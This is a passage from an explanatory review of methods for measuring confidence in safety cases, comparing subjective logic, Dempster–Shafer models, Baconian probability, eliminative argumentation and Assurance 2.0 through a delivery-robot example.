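Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, uses the same three amounts and calls them belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u). They add up to one, so we can draw any opinion as a point in a triangle whose corners are complete belief, complete disbelief and complete uncertainty. The assessor's opinion of the emergency stop, (0.70, 0.05, 0.25), is nearest to the belief corner. Opinions with no uncertainty lie on the side between the belief and disbelief corners and are ordinary probabilities.

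An opinion also includes a base rate (a), the probability that someone would give the claim without any evidence. The opinion's single probability is then b + a × u. With a base rate of 0.5, the probability that the emergency stop is adequate is 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.83.

Herd and colleagues give the standard way to calculate an opinion from evidence. If r items support the claim and s count against it, then:

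b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 is a conventional setting that controls how quickly uncertainty falls as evidence accumulates. The following invented opinions about the emergency stop all correspond to a probability of 0.90:

| Evidence | Base rate | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 items for, none against | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
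| 17 for, 1 against | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 89 for, 9 against | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

An assessor would want some tests in response to the first opinion and an explanation of the nine bad results in response to the last. But the old problem returns as soon as somebody converts the opinion back into a probability. In the first row, a company that knows nothing about its brake and assumes that most brakes are adequate still gets 0.90.

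Counting successful tests gives a belief that the stop will work on a particular occasion. If the robot brakes successfully in all 998 tests, the formula gives a belief of 0.998. The company's claim, however, is that the stop fails on fewer than one in 10,000 occasions. Every opinion corresponds to a beta distribution, a standard type of probability distribution, and with a base rate of 0.5 the distribution for these tests gives only about a 10% chance that the failure rate is that low.

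Subjective logic's link to beta distributions also makes it closer to Bayesian thinking than it looks. It records how spread out the probability distribution is, which was the recommendation in the Bayesian reply about Alice and Bob. The two sides differ more over claims like the completeness of the hazard list, where there are no repeated trials to count and somebody has to choose the three numbers by judgement.

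### A model without disbelief

Guiochet and colleagues based their definition of confidence on Dempster–Shafer theory but set disbelief to zero. Confidence in a claim A, written g(A), is the belief in A, and the rest, 1 − g(A), is uncertainty. They justified leaving out disbelief by assuming that engineers have observed all the evidence at the bottom of the tree and that none of it can be false. This simplification let them do the calculations with ordinary Bayesian network software.

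Their simplest rule is for a claim A that rests on one subclaim or item of evidence, B:

g(A) = p × g(B)

Here p is confidence in the step from B to A. Suppose the robot's engineers are 0.98 confident that the braking records are accurate, but 0.80 confident that tests on dry ground are appropriate for a claim about pavements in all weather. Their confidence in the claim is then 0.80 × 0.98, or about 0.78.

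Often a claim has two independent lines of support, and either would justify some confidence without the other. Guiochet and colleagues call this an alternative argument, a term they took from Cyra and Górski, who had earlier developed and tried out a Dempster–Shafer method of their own. For example, tests (B) and a mathematical proof (C) might both support the claim that a system is fit for use. If p and q are confidence in the two steps, the rule is:

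g(A) = p × g(B) + q × g(C) − p × q × g(B) × g(C)

In their numerical example, p is 0.9, q is 0.7, g(B) is 0.8 and g(C) is 0.7. The tests alone would give 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the proof alone would give 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Together they give 0.72 + 0.49 − 0.3528 = 0.8572. Subtracting the last term keeps the result from exceeding one.

In the sensitivity analysis, complete confidence in the tests raised the result to 0.949, and no confidence in them lowered it to 0.49, the figure for the proof alone. Because the model leaves out disbelief, the result is 0.49 whether nobody ran the tests or the system failed every one of them. If the system failed them all, no engineer should be 0.49 confident that it is fit for use, because the failures suggest that something is wrong with the proof or its assumptions. Like a single probability, the model cannot distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence against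 a claim.

Guiochet and colleagues say that engineers would remove any element of a safety case in which they had no confidence, so they might answer that engineers would not leave failed tests in one. But assessors worry about developers who can drop unfavourable evidence.

### Why perfect treatments do not give full confidence

Guiochet and colleagues call an argument complementary when its claim needs all of its subclaims. They use this type of argument for lists of hazards, where the system is safe only if every treatment works. Each hazard has a weight between 0 and 1, so that doubt about the treatment of a minor hazard reduces confidence less than doubt about the treatment of a severe one. The average of the weights, v, is the highest confidence the argument can give.

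Suppose collision has a weight of 1 and battery fire has a weight of 0.6, so that v is 0.8. For each treatment that has no support, the rule multiplies v by one minus that hazard's weight, and it sets confidence in safety to zero if no treatment has any support:

| Confidence in the emergency stop | Confidence in the thermal cut-off | Confidence in safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.32 |
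| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

For values in between, the software takes a weighted average of the four rows. The engineers' figures of 0.95 and 0.98 give (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.80) + (0.95 × 0.02 × 0.32), or about 0.75.

In the first row, the engineers are completely confident in both treatments but only 0.80 confident that the robot is safe. This is strange because the remaining doubt comes from battery fire having a lower weight than collision. Some doubt would be reasonable because the list of hazards may be incomplete, but the difference in weights has nothing to do with that.

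Guiochet and colleagues introduce the weights as the relative importance of each hazard, but they also take a weight below one to mean doubt about the reasoning. These two meanings can conflict. Suppose the engineers notice that the robot might scratch parked bicycles, give this minor hazard a weight of 0.2 and treat it perfectly. The average weight falls to 0.6, so the highest possible confidence in safety falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The company has made the robot safer and its hazard analysis more thorough, yet it would have got a higher score by ignoring the bicycles. Setting every weight to 1 removes the problem, but the rule then multiplies the confidence figures together without accounting for how serious each hazard is.

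This matters less if engineers use the model only for its stated purpose, which is to find weak points in a safety case. Guiochet and colleagues tried it on a robot that helps patients to walk. The network had 65 nodes, and all but two of its arguments were complementary, so any fault in the rule for complementary arguments would affect nearly the whole calculation. The software took a few minutes. They left the question of how to obtain the starting figures to future work.

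### Subjective logic for a whole safety case

The method that Herd and colleagues published in May 2026 reintroduces disbelief. It assigns every claim, assumption and item of evidence an opinion made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. It also assigns each link in the tree two more opinions about the conclusion, one if the premise is true and one if it is false.

In their example, a true premise gives 0.95 belief in the conclusion and 0.05 uncertainty, while a false premise gives complete disbelief. Each step therefore multiplies belief by 0.95, as Guiochet and colleagues' simplest rule would with p at 0.95, but it passes on all the disbelief, so failed tests now count against the claim. If an assessor's opinion of the evidence from the braking tests is (0.70, 0.05, 0.25), the opinion of the claim about the emergency stop is (0.665, 0.05, 0.285).

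The method also distinguishes two situations that the rule for alternative arguments treats alike. For a robot that needs only one of its two brakes, Herd and colleagues use a version of logical "or". If the company instead tests a single brake in two ways, both sets of tests are evidence about the same brake, so the method pools them. The method also assigns each assumption its own opinion. An engineer can keep the assumption of dry ground attached to the claim about the brake, or include doubt about it in the calculation once. If the doubt is included, the method prevents anyone from counting it again further up the tree.

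Herd and colleagues tried this on a small argument with seven claims. With complete belief in all the evidence, the opinion on the top-level claim was (0.86, 0, 0.14). All the uncertainty came from the links, so an assessor could ask the developer to justify particular steps of reasoning. With more realistic opinions on the evidence, the result was (0.74, 0.05, 0.21). One claim had no evidence, but this did not lower the result because the claim was only additional support for another one.

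Complete disbelief seems a doubtful setting for false premises. If "The braking tests support the claim" is false, the brake may have failed, or somebody may have recorded the distances wrongly. Bad records are no evidence that the brake is bad, but complete disbelief treats both cases alike. Herd and colleagues recommend high disbelief when there are few data about what happens if a premise is false. This is cautious, but it turns ignorance into evidence against the claim, and subjective logic was meant to keep the two separate. An engineer could use complete uncertainty instead where the only problem is that the evidence is worthless.

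The method assumes that pieces of evidence are independent, and somebody must supply two opinions for every link. That is manageable for seven claims but would take a lot of work for a safety case with hundreds of elements. Herd and colleagues suggest using data where they exist and expert judgement otherwise, but they did not study how well people can form such opinions.

Several of the same researchers had already worked on defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt part of an argument. An older approach calculates belief, disbelief and uncertainty from the number of defeaters that engineers have ruled out. In *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases*, fortiss describes a software tool that uses this approach. In one example, the engineers have ruled out 15 of the 29 defeaters under the top-level claim. That count does not show whether the other 14 are real faults or whether nobody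 has checked them yet.

*Integrating defeaters into Subjective Logic-based quantitative assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) formally defines defeaters and shows how to calculate belief, disbelief and uncertainty in an argument that contains them. This lets an objection change the result, where earlier it might only have been recorded as a comment. But somebody has to think of a defeater before it can be included. If an engineer thinks of the cyclist behind the robot, the company can lower its belief that the hazard list is complete. Otherwise, it can only leave some general uncertainty on that claim, and subjective logic does not determine how much would be enough.

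## Confidence as the removal of reasons for doubt

An assessor who learns only that the company is 0.25 uncertain about its hazard list cannot tell what the company should do next. A list of specific doubts would be more useful, such as that the engineers may have analysed last year's design or never watched the robot in traffic. Some researchers therefore hold that confidence grows as people find and answer such doubts. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt". On this view, confidence need not be a probability, and some supporters do not give it a number.

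### A separate argument for confidence

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed that developers write two arguments instead of one. The safety argument covers only the system, its hazards and what the developers did about them. The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. Hawkins and colleagues complained that developers who mixed the two included anything that might bear on safety. The resulting arguments were large and rambling, and reviewers easily overlooked their weak points.

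The two arguments meet at marked points on the diagram, called assurance claim points. A mark can go on the link between a claim and its subclaims, between a claim and its evidence, or between the argument and background information it relies on. At each mark, the developer has to show good reason to believe the step, that they have identified the gaps in their knowledge about it, and that the remaining gaps are acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues call such a gap an assurance deficit.

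In the robot's tree, the claim "The engineers have identified every hazard that matters" would move to the confidence argument, because it is about the engineers' list rather than the robot. The safety argument would cite the list as background information, with a mark on the link. For that mark, the company would explain who carried out the hazard analysis and how, and would record as an assurance deficit that nobody had watched the robot in traffic. The link between the emergency stop and the braking tests would have its own mark, and the deficit there would be the lack of tests on wet ground.

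Hawkins and colleagues list four ways to reduce a deficit. For wet ground, the company could change the design by adding a second brake, or change how it uses the robot by keeping it indoors when it rains. It could also extend the braking tests, or add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, such as a calculation of stopping distances.

The developer can accept a remaining deficit by arguing that contrary evidence probably does not exist, or that the safety argument does not depend much on the point in doubt. One of their examples is an insulin pump whose design documents would become inaccurate if patients altered the pump. They answer that nobody has reported tampering and that the pump's own checks would probably detect it. The second answer is stronger, since patients who alter their pumps may not report it. Neither way of accepting a deficit helps much with the robot's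 hazard list, because the safety argument depends heavily on the list and the engineers cannot easily judge how likely they are to have missed a hazard.

Hawkins and colleagues reported that early use of the method produced clearer arguments and a smaller core safety argument. They conceded that a large safety case may have too many steps to give each one its own confidence argument. They left numerical estimates of confidence to "those who believe that quantification can reap further utility".

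### Three kinds of defeater

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to express confidence as a number. Their paper, *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, builds on the idea of a separate confidence argument and uses eliminative induction, which goes back to the philosopher Francis Bacon. In eliminative induction, a claim gains support when people rule out reasons for doubting it, so a successful test that rules out no doubt adds no support.

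Defeaters can be classified by the part of an argument they attack. Suppose someone argues that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. A rebutting defeater is a reason the claim may be false, such as Harry having renounced his British citizenship. An undermining defeater is a reason the evidence may be false, such as Harry having been born in London, in which case he may still be British. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence may not establish the claim even if it is true. For example, if Harry's parents were foreigners who had not legally settled in Bermuda, being born there is not enough to make him British.

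The robot's two doubts could take any of these forms:

| Defeater | What it attacks | Emergency stop | Hazard list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The stop fails on steep hills | A cyclist could run into the robot from behind |
| Undermining | The evidence | Somebody recorded the braking distances wrongly | The records describe an earlier design |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Tests on dry ground do not show how the robot brakes in rain | The method of analysis ignores other road users |

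The type of defeater affects what the company should do if the doubt is justified. If the stop does fail on steep hills, the company has to improve the brake or restrict its claim to flatter streets. If somebody recorded the distances wrongly, the company needs to repeat the tests.

### Doubts removed out of doubts found

Goodenough and colleagues express confidence in a claim as "i out of n", where n is the number of doubts engineers have found about the claim and i is the number they have removed. They call this the claim's Baconian probability. A score of 0 out of n means nobody has removed any doubts yet, not that the claim is false, and n out of n means total confidence. The score is not a fraction, so 2 out of 4 is not the same as 1 out of 2.

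Their main example is a program with four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an error so serious that the block fails whenever it runs. A single test runs three of the four blocks successfully. They count the doubts as follows:

1. Each block might contain such an error. The test rules this out for three blocks, which gives 3 out of 4.
2. The method of judging the test might be wrong, the test might have used a different version of the program, or the record of which blocks ran might be wrong. Nobody has checked any of these, which gives 0 out of 3.
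3. The reasoning from successful runs to the claim might be invalid. It follows from the definition of the error, which gives 1 out of 1.

The total is 4 out of 8. Goodenough and colleagues compare this approach with ordinary probability. If each block has one chance in a thousand of containing such an error, the probability that the program has none is 0.996 before any testing and 0.999 after the test. They think going from 0 to 3 out of 4 on the first set of doubts better shows what the test achieved.

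The score describes the progress of the checking better, but anyone deciding whether to run the program would also want to know the 0.996. Goodenough and colleagues define confidence as belief in the truth of a claim, yet say that it has "little or nothing to do with" the probability that the claim is true. That is hard to accept if the score is supposed to guide a decision. They do want to know how likely a whole system is to be safe, and suggest stating that probability in the top-level claim and then counting the doubts about that claim.

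### Is 5 out of 7 better than 50 out of 70?

Suppose one team has removed 5 of 7 doubts about the robot and another has removed 50 of 70. Both have removed the same percentage, and researchers have given reasons to prefer each result.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein say in *Eliminative Induction* (2013) that the number of doubts left matters most. By this standard, removing 5 out of 7 doubts is better than leaving 20, because only 2 remain. In their example, the claim is that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous, and the developers have removed 4 out of 6 doubts. The remaining two are that the people who tried the keypad, or the conditions in which they used it, may not have been typical. The developers should consider working on these next.

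Duan, Rayadurgam and colleagues (2016), in *Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases Using the Beta Distribution*, prefer larger numbers. They consider 8 out of 10 better than 4 out of 5 because the developers found and removed more doubts. They turn the score into a beta distribution, with the number of doubts removed (a) and the number left (b) as its parameters. They measure uncertainty by the distance between the two points where the curve changes from bending one way to bending the other:

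uncertainty = 2 × √[(a − 1)(b − 1) / (a + b − 3)] / (a + b − 2)

This gives 0.40 for 5 out of 7 and 0.11 for 50 out of 70, so the second team looks much less uncertain.

But the second team may have split each of the first team's doubts into ten narrower ones. "Nobody tested the brake on wet ground" could become separate doubts about drizzle, heavy rain, puddles, wet leaves and so on. Both teams would then have the same evidence, but the formula would give the second team much less uncertainty, and a count of remaining doubts would make it look ten times worse. Goodenough and colleagues noticed this problem in their program, which has two paths. The test follows one of them, so it scores 1 out of 2 if they count paths and 3 out of 4 if they count blocks. They concluded that nobody should compare scores from different arguments.

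Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, traced the difficulty to a change in the definition. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who first formalised Baconian probability, meant it as a rank. His example was Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch checked whether bees would return to sugar on a blue card, and varied things such as shape and smell to rule out other explanations. In Cohen's scheme, researchers order such variations by importance, and each test adds a new variation to those in the earlier tests. A hypothesis that passes the fifth test has therefore passed the first four, so it has more support than a similar one that passed only four in the same series. The ranks do not show how much more, and nobody can add them up or compare them with ranks from another series. On Cohen's definition, then,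 there is no answer to whether 5 out of 7 is better than 50 out of 70.

The score that Goodenough and colleagues use drops the ordering, so every doubt counts equally. Graydon gives the example of a test report with two doubts. The testers may have tested the wrong version of the software, or random memory errors may have corrupted the report while somebody was writing it. The first doubt is serious and the second is almost absurd, but removing either gives 1 out of 2. If the robot's engineers had removed 2 out of 4 serious doubts, they could therefore raise their score to 8 out of 10 by adding six trivial doubts and removing them all.

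The Software Engineering Institute group assumed that developers would not list trivial doubts to improve their scores. Graydon answered that even honest analysts can divide the same uncertainty into different numbers of doubts. Most doubts might still be similar enough in importance for the score to be useful, but Graydon knew of no study that had tested this. He recommended giving the score a new name and telling readers that nobody had yet shown it to be valid.

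Doubts that nobody has raised are a bigger problem. If the engineers think of five doubts about their hazard list and remove them all, they score 5 out of 5, which means total confidence. When somebody then thinks of the cyclist, the score falls to 5 out of 6, although the company now knows more. A team that stops looking early can therefore score better than one that keeps going. Goodenough and colleagues accept that nobody can find every defeater. Their method allows engineers to list "we have missed a hazard" as a defeater, but gives it no more weight than a doubt about one braking record.

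In a later paper, *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) drop the count. They rate confidence as unknown, low, moderate or high, and expect the developer to explain each rating. In one example, inspecting and testing a sorting program gives moderate confidence that it has no defects, and a formal proof would raise this to high. Adding trivial doubts no longer automatically improves the result, but two engineers may still disagree about what counts as moderate.

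### Whether answering a doubt raises confidence

Suppose somebody points out the danger to cyclists, and the company makes the robot brake more gently and fits a brake light. Diemert and colleagues, in the survey of methods that accompanied their interviews, describe two views on whether an assessor should now be more confident than before anyone mentioned cyclists. On one view, answering a doubt only returns the argument to where it was before the doubt. On the other, the developer deserves some extra credit for finding the doubt and dealing with it.

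The right answer probably depends on what the assessor believed at the start. An assessor who already suspected that the engineers had overlooked other road users should become more confident. An assessor who had never thought of cyclists would lose confidence on hearing about them and regain some of it after the changes. This assessor could end up less confident than at the start, because engineers who missed cyclists may also have missed dogs. But if several people had searched hard for missing hazards and found only this one, their search would be a good reason to trust the list. Giving a fixed amount of credit for each answered doubt would not reflect these differences.

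### The objection from confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what people already believe. Engineers whose job is to argue that a robot is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is safe, and may interpret unclear results in its favour. Leveson thinks they should look for ways it could be dangerous.

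The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues quote the official review, which found that everyone involved in the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. They thought they were writing down something they already knew.

Many supporters of safety cases accept that confirmation bias is a real danger. The Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), written by British practitioners and academics, warns that a bias towards seeking support for a claim can reduce confidence in the conclusion, and advises developers to seek counter-evidence. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby call confirmation bias a valid concern in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024), and use defeaters in their own method.

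They reply to Leveson that a safety case can include a deliberate search for its own faults. Barrett and colleagues add that outsiders should take part, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. An outsider whose task is to find flaws has less reason than the developer to interpret unclear results favourably. This seems to answer the objection well, as long as the outsiders have enough time and access to the system and do not depend on the developer for future work.

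Simply listing doubts is a weaker answer. People who believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" could have listed a few easy doubts and dismissed them. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues concede that a list of doubts only changes the question from whether the subclaims fully support the top-level claim to whether anyone has missed a doubt. The developer must then also argue that the search for doubts was thorough, based for example on the method used and the experience of the people involved.

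### What practitioners have found

Engineers now usually call the method eliminative argumentation. Millet, Diemert and colleagues used it in a 509-element safety case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage. The software company BlackBerry QNX added it to the GSN diagrams it was already drawing, and the company's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* reports that this "changed the face of GSN completely".

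Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, of whom 12 had used defeaters and generally found them valuable. One worked for an organisation that had written a safety case for every release of its product. The first time it looked for defeaters, it found about 25 problems that its ordinary safety cases had missed, and about 12 of them were hard to fix. Finding real faults is better evidence for the method than a high score would be, but this is only one person's account, and a fresh review of any kind might have found some of the same problems.

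The practitioners also said that engineers can often reword a claim as a defeater. For example, "we tested the brake in the rain" can become the doubt that nobody tested it in the rain, which the test results then remove. This could make a safety case look more thorough without any new evidence. Some practitioners wanted to keep answered doubts in the final version because these recorded real problems and their solutions. Others worried that readers unfamiliar with the method would criticise the case unfairly.

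The practitioners also lacked a clear rule for when to stop looking for doubts, whereas some other safety analyses have completion criteria. Goodenough and colleagues advise stopping when no further doubt is credible, but an engineer with a deadline may reach that point sooner than an assessor or a cyclist who rides behind the robot every morning.

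## Confidence as a sound argument that new information would not overturn

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing and judging assurance cases, includes a rule for when to stop looking for doubts. Developers can stop when the case is indefeasible, meaning that they have dealt with doubts so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision to use the system.

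Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence as a person's degree of belief that the case is indefeasible. They do not think a single number can measure it, and they want the belief to rest on four assessments. Two concern the support for the top-level claim, namely whether the argument is logically sound and how probable its claims are. The other two concern the objections people have raised and the risk from doubts the developers have decided to accept.

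### A stopped clock

The idea comes from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, illustrates the flaw in this definition with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock, and it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and justified, but she is right only by luck.

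Some philosophers therefore added that knowledge must have no defeaters. "The clock has stopped" is a defeater, because Alice would no longer have a good reason for her belief if she learned it. The robot's company would be in Alice's position if the brake was good but the instrument measuring its stopping distance had been stuck on a good reading throughout the tests.

Engineers cannot check their beliefs against the truth directly, so Rushby drops the requirement of truth and keeps the demanding standard of justification. Under that standard, engineers should be so sure they have dealt with all the objections that they cannot imagine new information that would change their minds.

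### Why every step should be deductive

The first assessment treats the safety case as an informal proof. A step is deductive if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and inductive if the premises only make the conclusion likely. Most accounts of safety cases allow inductive steps. Bloomfield and Rushby want to avoid them because a step whose premises do not guarantee its conclusion is missing something, and the gap could hide a safety flaw.

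Showing that an aircraft's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe is not enough to show that the aircraft is safe. Other properties, such as response time, are easier to divide among subsystems. Rushby imagines a system that must respond within 10 milliseconds and has three subsystems that take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds. The system meets its limit if the subsystems run one after another and the connections between them add no more than 1 millisecond. That condition is a side-claim, which must hold for the step from the subsystems' times to the system's time to be valid.

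If W is the side-claim, S is all the subclaims together and C is the claim above them, the step has this form:

if W is true, then (if S is true, C is true)

This is logically the same as:

if W and S are both true, C is true

The side-claim is therefore one more premise, and the developer must support it with evidence or openly assume it. Suppose the company uses successful braking tests to argue that the stop works on the town's pavements. The side-claim is that the test conditions represent those pavements. Tests on dry ground do not establish this, and the assessor can see which claim lacks support. The completeness claim is also a side-claim, because the company needs it to argue that the robot is safe from the fact that individual hazards have been treated.

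Developers can use inductive steps while a case is unfinished. As a reminder to return to the problem, they can add a side-claim to the step that reads "something missing here" and leave it without evidence.

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. Assurance 2.0 allows only five kinds of step, which makes it easy for software to check that the parts of the argument fit together. People have to read the written justification for each step and judge the argument either sound or unsound.

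### What the tests measured and what they mean

Evidence rarely proves a claim about safety, so Bloomfield and Rushby divide its use into two steps. They first use the evidence to support a claim about what was measured, then argue from that claim to one about what the measurement means.

American bombing raids in the Second World War illustrate the difference. Planes that returned had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, so the fuselage seemed to need more armour. But the measurements left out the planes that had not come back, including those with heavy engine damage, and the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour on the engines.

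The robot's company might describe what it measured as "the emergency stop passed 1,000 tests". In a similar example, Bloomfield and Rushby point out that almost any system will eventually pass any number of tests if failures along the way do not count. The company should instead claim that the stop worked 1,000 times in a row and that nobody observed any other failures. It can then use statistical theory to support a claim about how often the stop fails.

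### Weighing the evidence

A high probability may owe more to the starting belief than to the evidence, so Assurance 2.0 uses confirmation measures, which estimate how much the evidence itself contributed. One comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes:

Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C given E) / P(C)]

Here P(C) is the probability of the claim before the evidence E, and P(C given E) is its probability afterwards. The logarithm makes the measure positive if the evidence supports the claim, zero if the evidence is irrelevant and negative if it counts against the claim. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, an expert's probability for the claim rises from 0.5 (neutral) to 0.9 (confident). With logarithms to base 10, the Keynes measure is log(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.26. They call this "rather lukewarm" and suggest checking how well the evidence distinguishes the claim from its negation.

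The mathematician I. J. Good's measure, which dates from wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, does this directly:

Good(C, E) = log [P(E given C) / P(E given not-C)]

Good's measure compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the odds after the evidence to the odds before. The expert's odds rise from 1:1 to 9:1, so the measure is log₁₀ 9, or about 0.95.

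| Probability before | Probability after | Keynes | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 1.04 |

The result of 0.26 looks weak partly because the expert started at 0.5. From there, the Keynes measure cannot exceed 0.30 even if the evidence makes the expert certain. A company could not sensibly set one pass mark on this measure for every claim, because the result could never exceed 0.05 for an expert who was 0.9 sure at the start. The two measures also disagree about whether the first or third row shows stronger evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby accept such disagreements because they expect the measures to agree when evidence is strong, and because each makes the expert consider a different question.

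To apply Good's measure to the emergency stop, suppose it works in 1,000 successive tests. If it only just meets its claim and fails once in 10,000 uses, the chance of this result is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.905. The chance of the same result if the claim is false depends on how bad the stop is:

| Failure rate if the claim is false | Chance of 1,000 successes | Good's measure |
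|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.00004 | 4.32 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.82 | 0.04 |

The tests are excellent evidence that the brake is not terrible, but almost no evidence that it fails once in 10,000 uses rather than once in 5,000. The company would need about 23,000 successes in a row to reach a measure of 1 in that comparison. Tests on dry ground would succeed whether or not the brake has a fault that appears only in rain, so their measure for that fault is zero, however many the company runs.

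After many successful tests, another success is no surprise, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the brake's control software. They do not insist on numbers. An assessor can apply the main idea just by asking whether a bad brake would have produced the same results.

### Probabilities for an argument that is already sound

A sound case may barely reach the required standard of evidence or far exceed it. The second assessment measures this difference by assigning probabilities to the claims, but only after people have judged the argument sound. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that other numerical methods go wrong because they use a single calculation to judge both soundness and strength.

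Probabilities can help a company decide how much evidence is worth paying for. Rushby notes that the aviation standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for software at level D, three levels lower. It would be useful to know how much confidence the 45 additional objectives provide. In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby published new rules for combining the probabilities, but indefeasibility and the search for objections remain their main tests.

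### Challenging the argument

The third assessment uses defeaters, which are doubts that anyone reviewing the case can attach to any part of the tree. The claim a doubt affects then counts as unsupported. If an investigation refutes the doubt, the claim counts as supported again. If the doubt turns out to be justified, the developers have to change the argument or the system, or show that the problem is small enough to accept.

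A false subclaim also leaves the claim above it unsupported rather than false, which avoids the problem with complete disbelief in Herd and colleagues' example.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that counting the doubts removed can work if people do it carefully, but they warn that developers can raise the count with trivial variations. They would rather judge the search for doubts as engineers judge a hazard analysis, by the method's past record and how carefully people applied it. They also suggest asking a separate team to write a countercase arguing that the system is unsafe, and that team needs only one strong objection to succeed.

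### Doubts that remain

The fourth assessment covers residual doubts, which the developers know about and accept. Engineers might design a system to survive two faults because experience suggests this is enough, although a third fault is always possible. For each doubt, the developers consider how likely they are to be wrong and the worst that could then happen.

A doubt is "significant" if its risk is above an agreed threshold, and the developers must not accept it. A "minor" doubt has a risk below the threshold, but many together might exceed it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that 10 might be acceptable but not 100. Minor doubts are "manageable" if the developers keep their number and combined risk low enough. Doubts such as a software checker's complaints about programming style are "negligible" because even a large group of them poses little risk.

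Bloomfield and Rushby find it awkward that developers become confident that the system has no critical faults while ignoring doubts that might reveal some. They justify ignoring these doubts on the grounds that the risk is insignificant, but for now they leave both the risk estimate and the threshold for significance to expert judgement. The decision to accept a doubt can therefore depend on the same kind of rough probability that they consider secondary elsewhere.

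### Is indefeasibility just confidence under another name?

Defining confidence this way is partly circular, because an argument is indefeasible if the people judging it are confident that no credible doubt could change the decision. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal of Assurance 2.0 as "qualitative confidence" that nobody has overlooked or failed to resolve such a doubt.

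Rushby even turns the judgement back into a number. A sound case for critical software should justify a probability of at least 0.9 that the software has no faults. If p is that probability and f is the chance that faulty software fails on any one use, then:

chance of surviving n uses = p + (1 − p) × (1 − f)ⁿ

If p is 0.9, the chance of survival stays above 0.9 no matter how many times the system is used. One interpretation of the 0.9 is that if ten systems passed the same evaluation, at most one would ever have a critical failure. Rushby admits that such figures rest on "very subjective grounds" and that the final decision to accept a case is purely a human judgement.

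Indefeasibility specifies what people should check before they make that judgement, but does not replace it. If two engineers call a case indefeasible, they are both saying at least that each step is deductive or openly marked as an exception, that the side-claims have support and that somebody has dealt with every recorded doubt.

They could still disagree about whether this is true. Experience with the method is also limited. Barrett and colleagues point out that at most two of the 19 practitioners in the interview study named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence, although Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory were named no more often. More recently, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, the British organisation Arcadia Impact used Assurance 2.0 to structure an outside review of Google DeepMind's research into whether language models had dangerous capabilities.

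### Who decides which doubts are credible?

Developers decide first, and assessors then review their decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to finish with a "sentencing statement" explaining why they trust their own verdict. In it, they might say that they understand the system, have actively explored doubts and have identified what evidence could disprove the case. If developers and assessors disagree about an objection, each side can write its own argument. This makes the disagreement easier to examine, but someone with authority still has to settle it.

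Reviewers might also raise endless far-fetched objections. Rushby replies that the developers of an indefeasible case can dismiss these quickly, because they will already have recorded their reasons for rejecting them. But complacent developers, such as those behind the Nimrod's safety case, could dismiss objections just as quickly. An independent reviewer therefore needs to examine the recorded reasons.

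Another difficulty is that new information can be misleading. In a standard philosophical example, we see Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to us, his mother says that he is away and has an identical twin, but she has dementia and there is no twin. If we learned only what she said, we would doubt a correct belief. Similarly, a false report that the robot had injured a child might persuade the company to withdraw it, even if the safety case was right.

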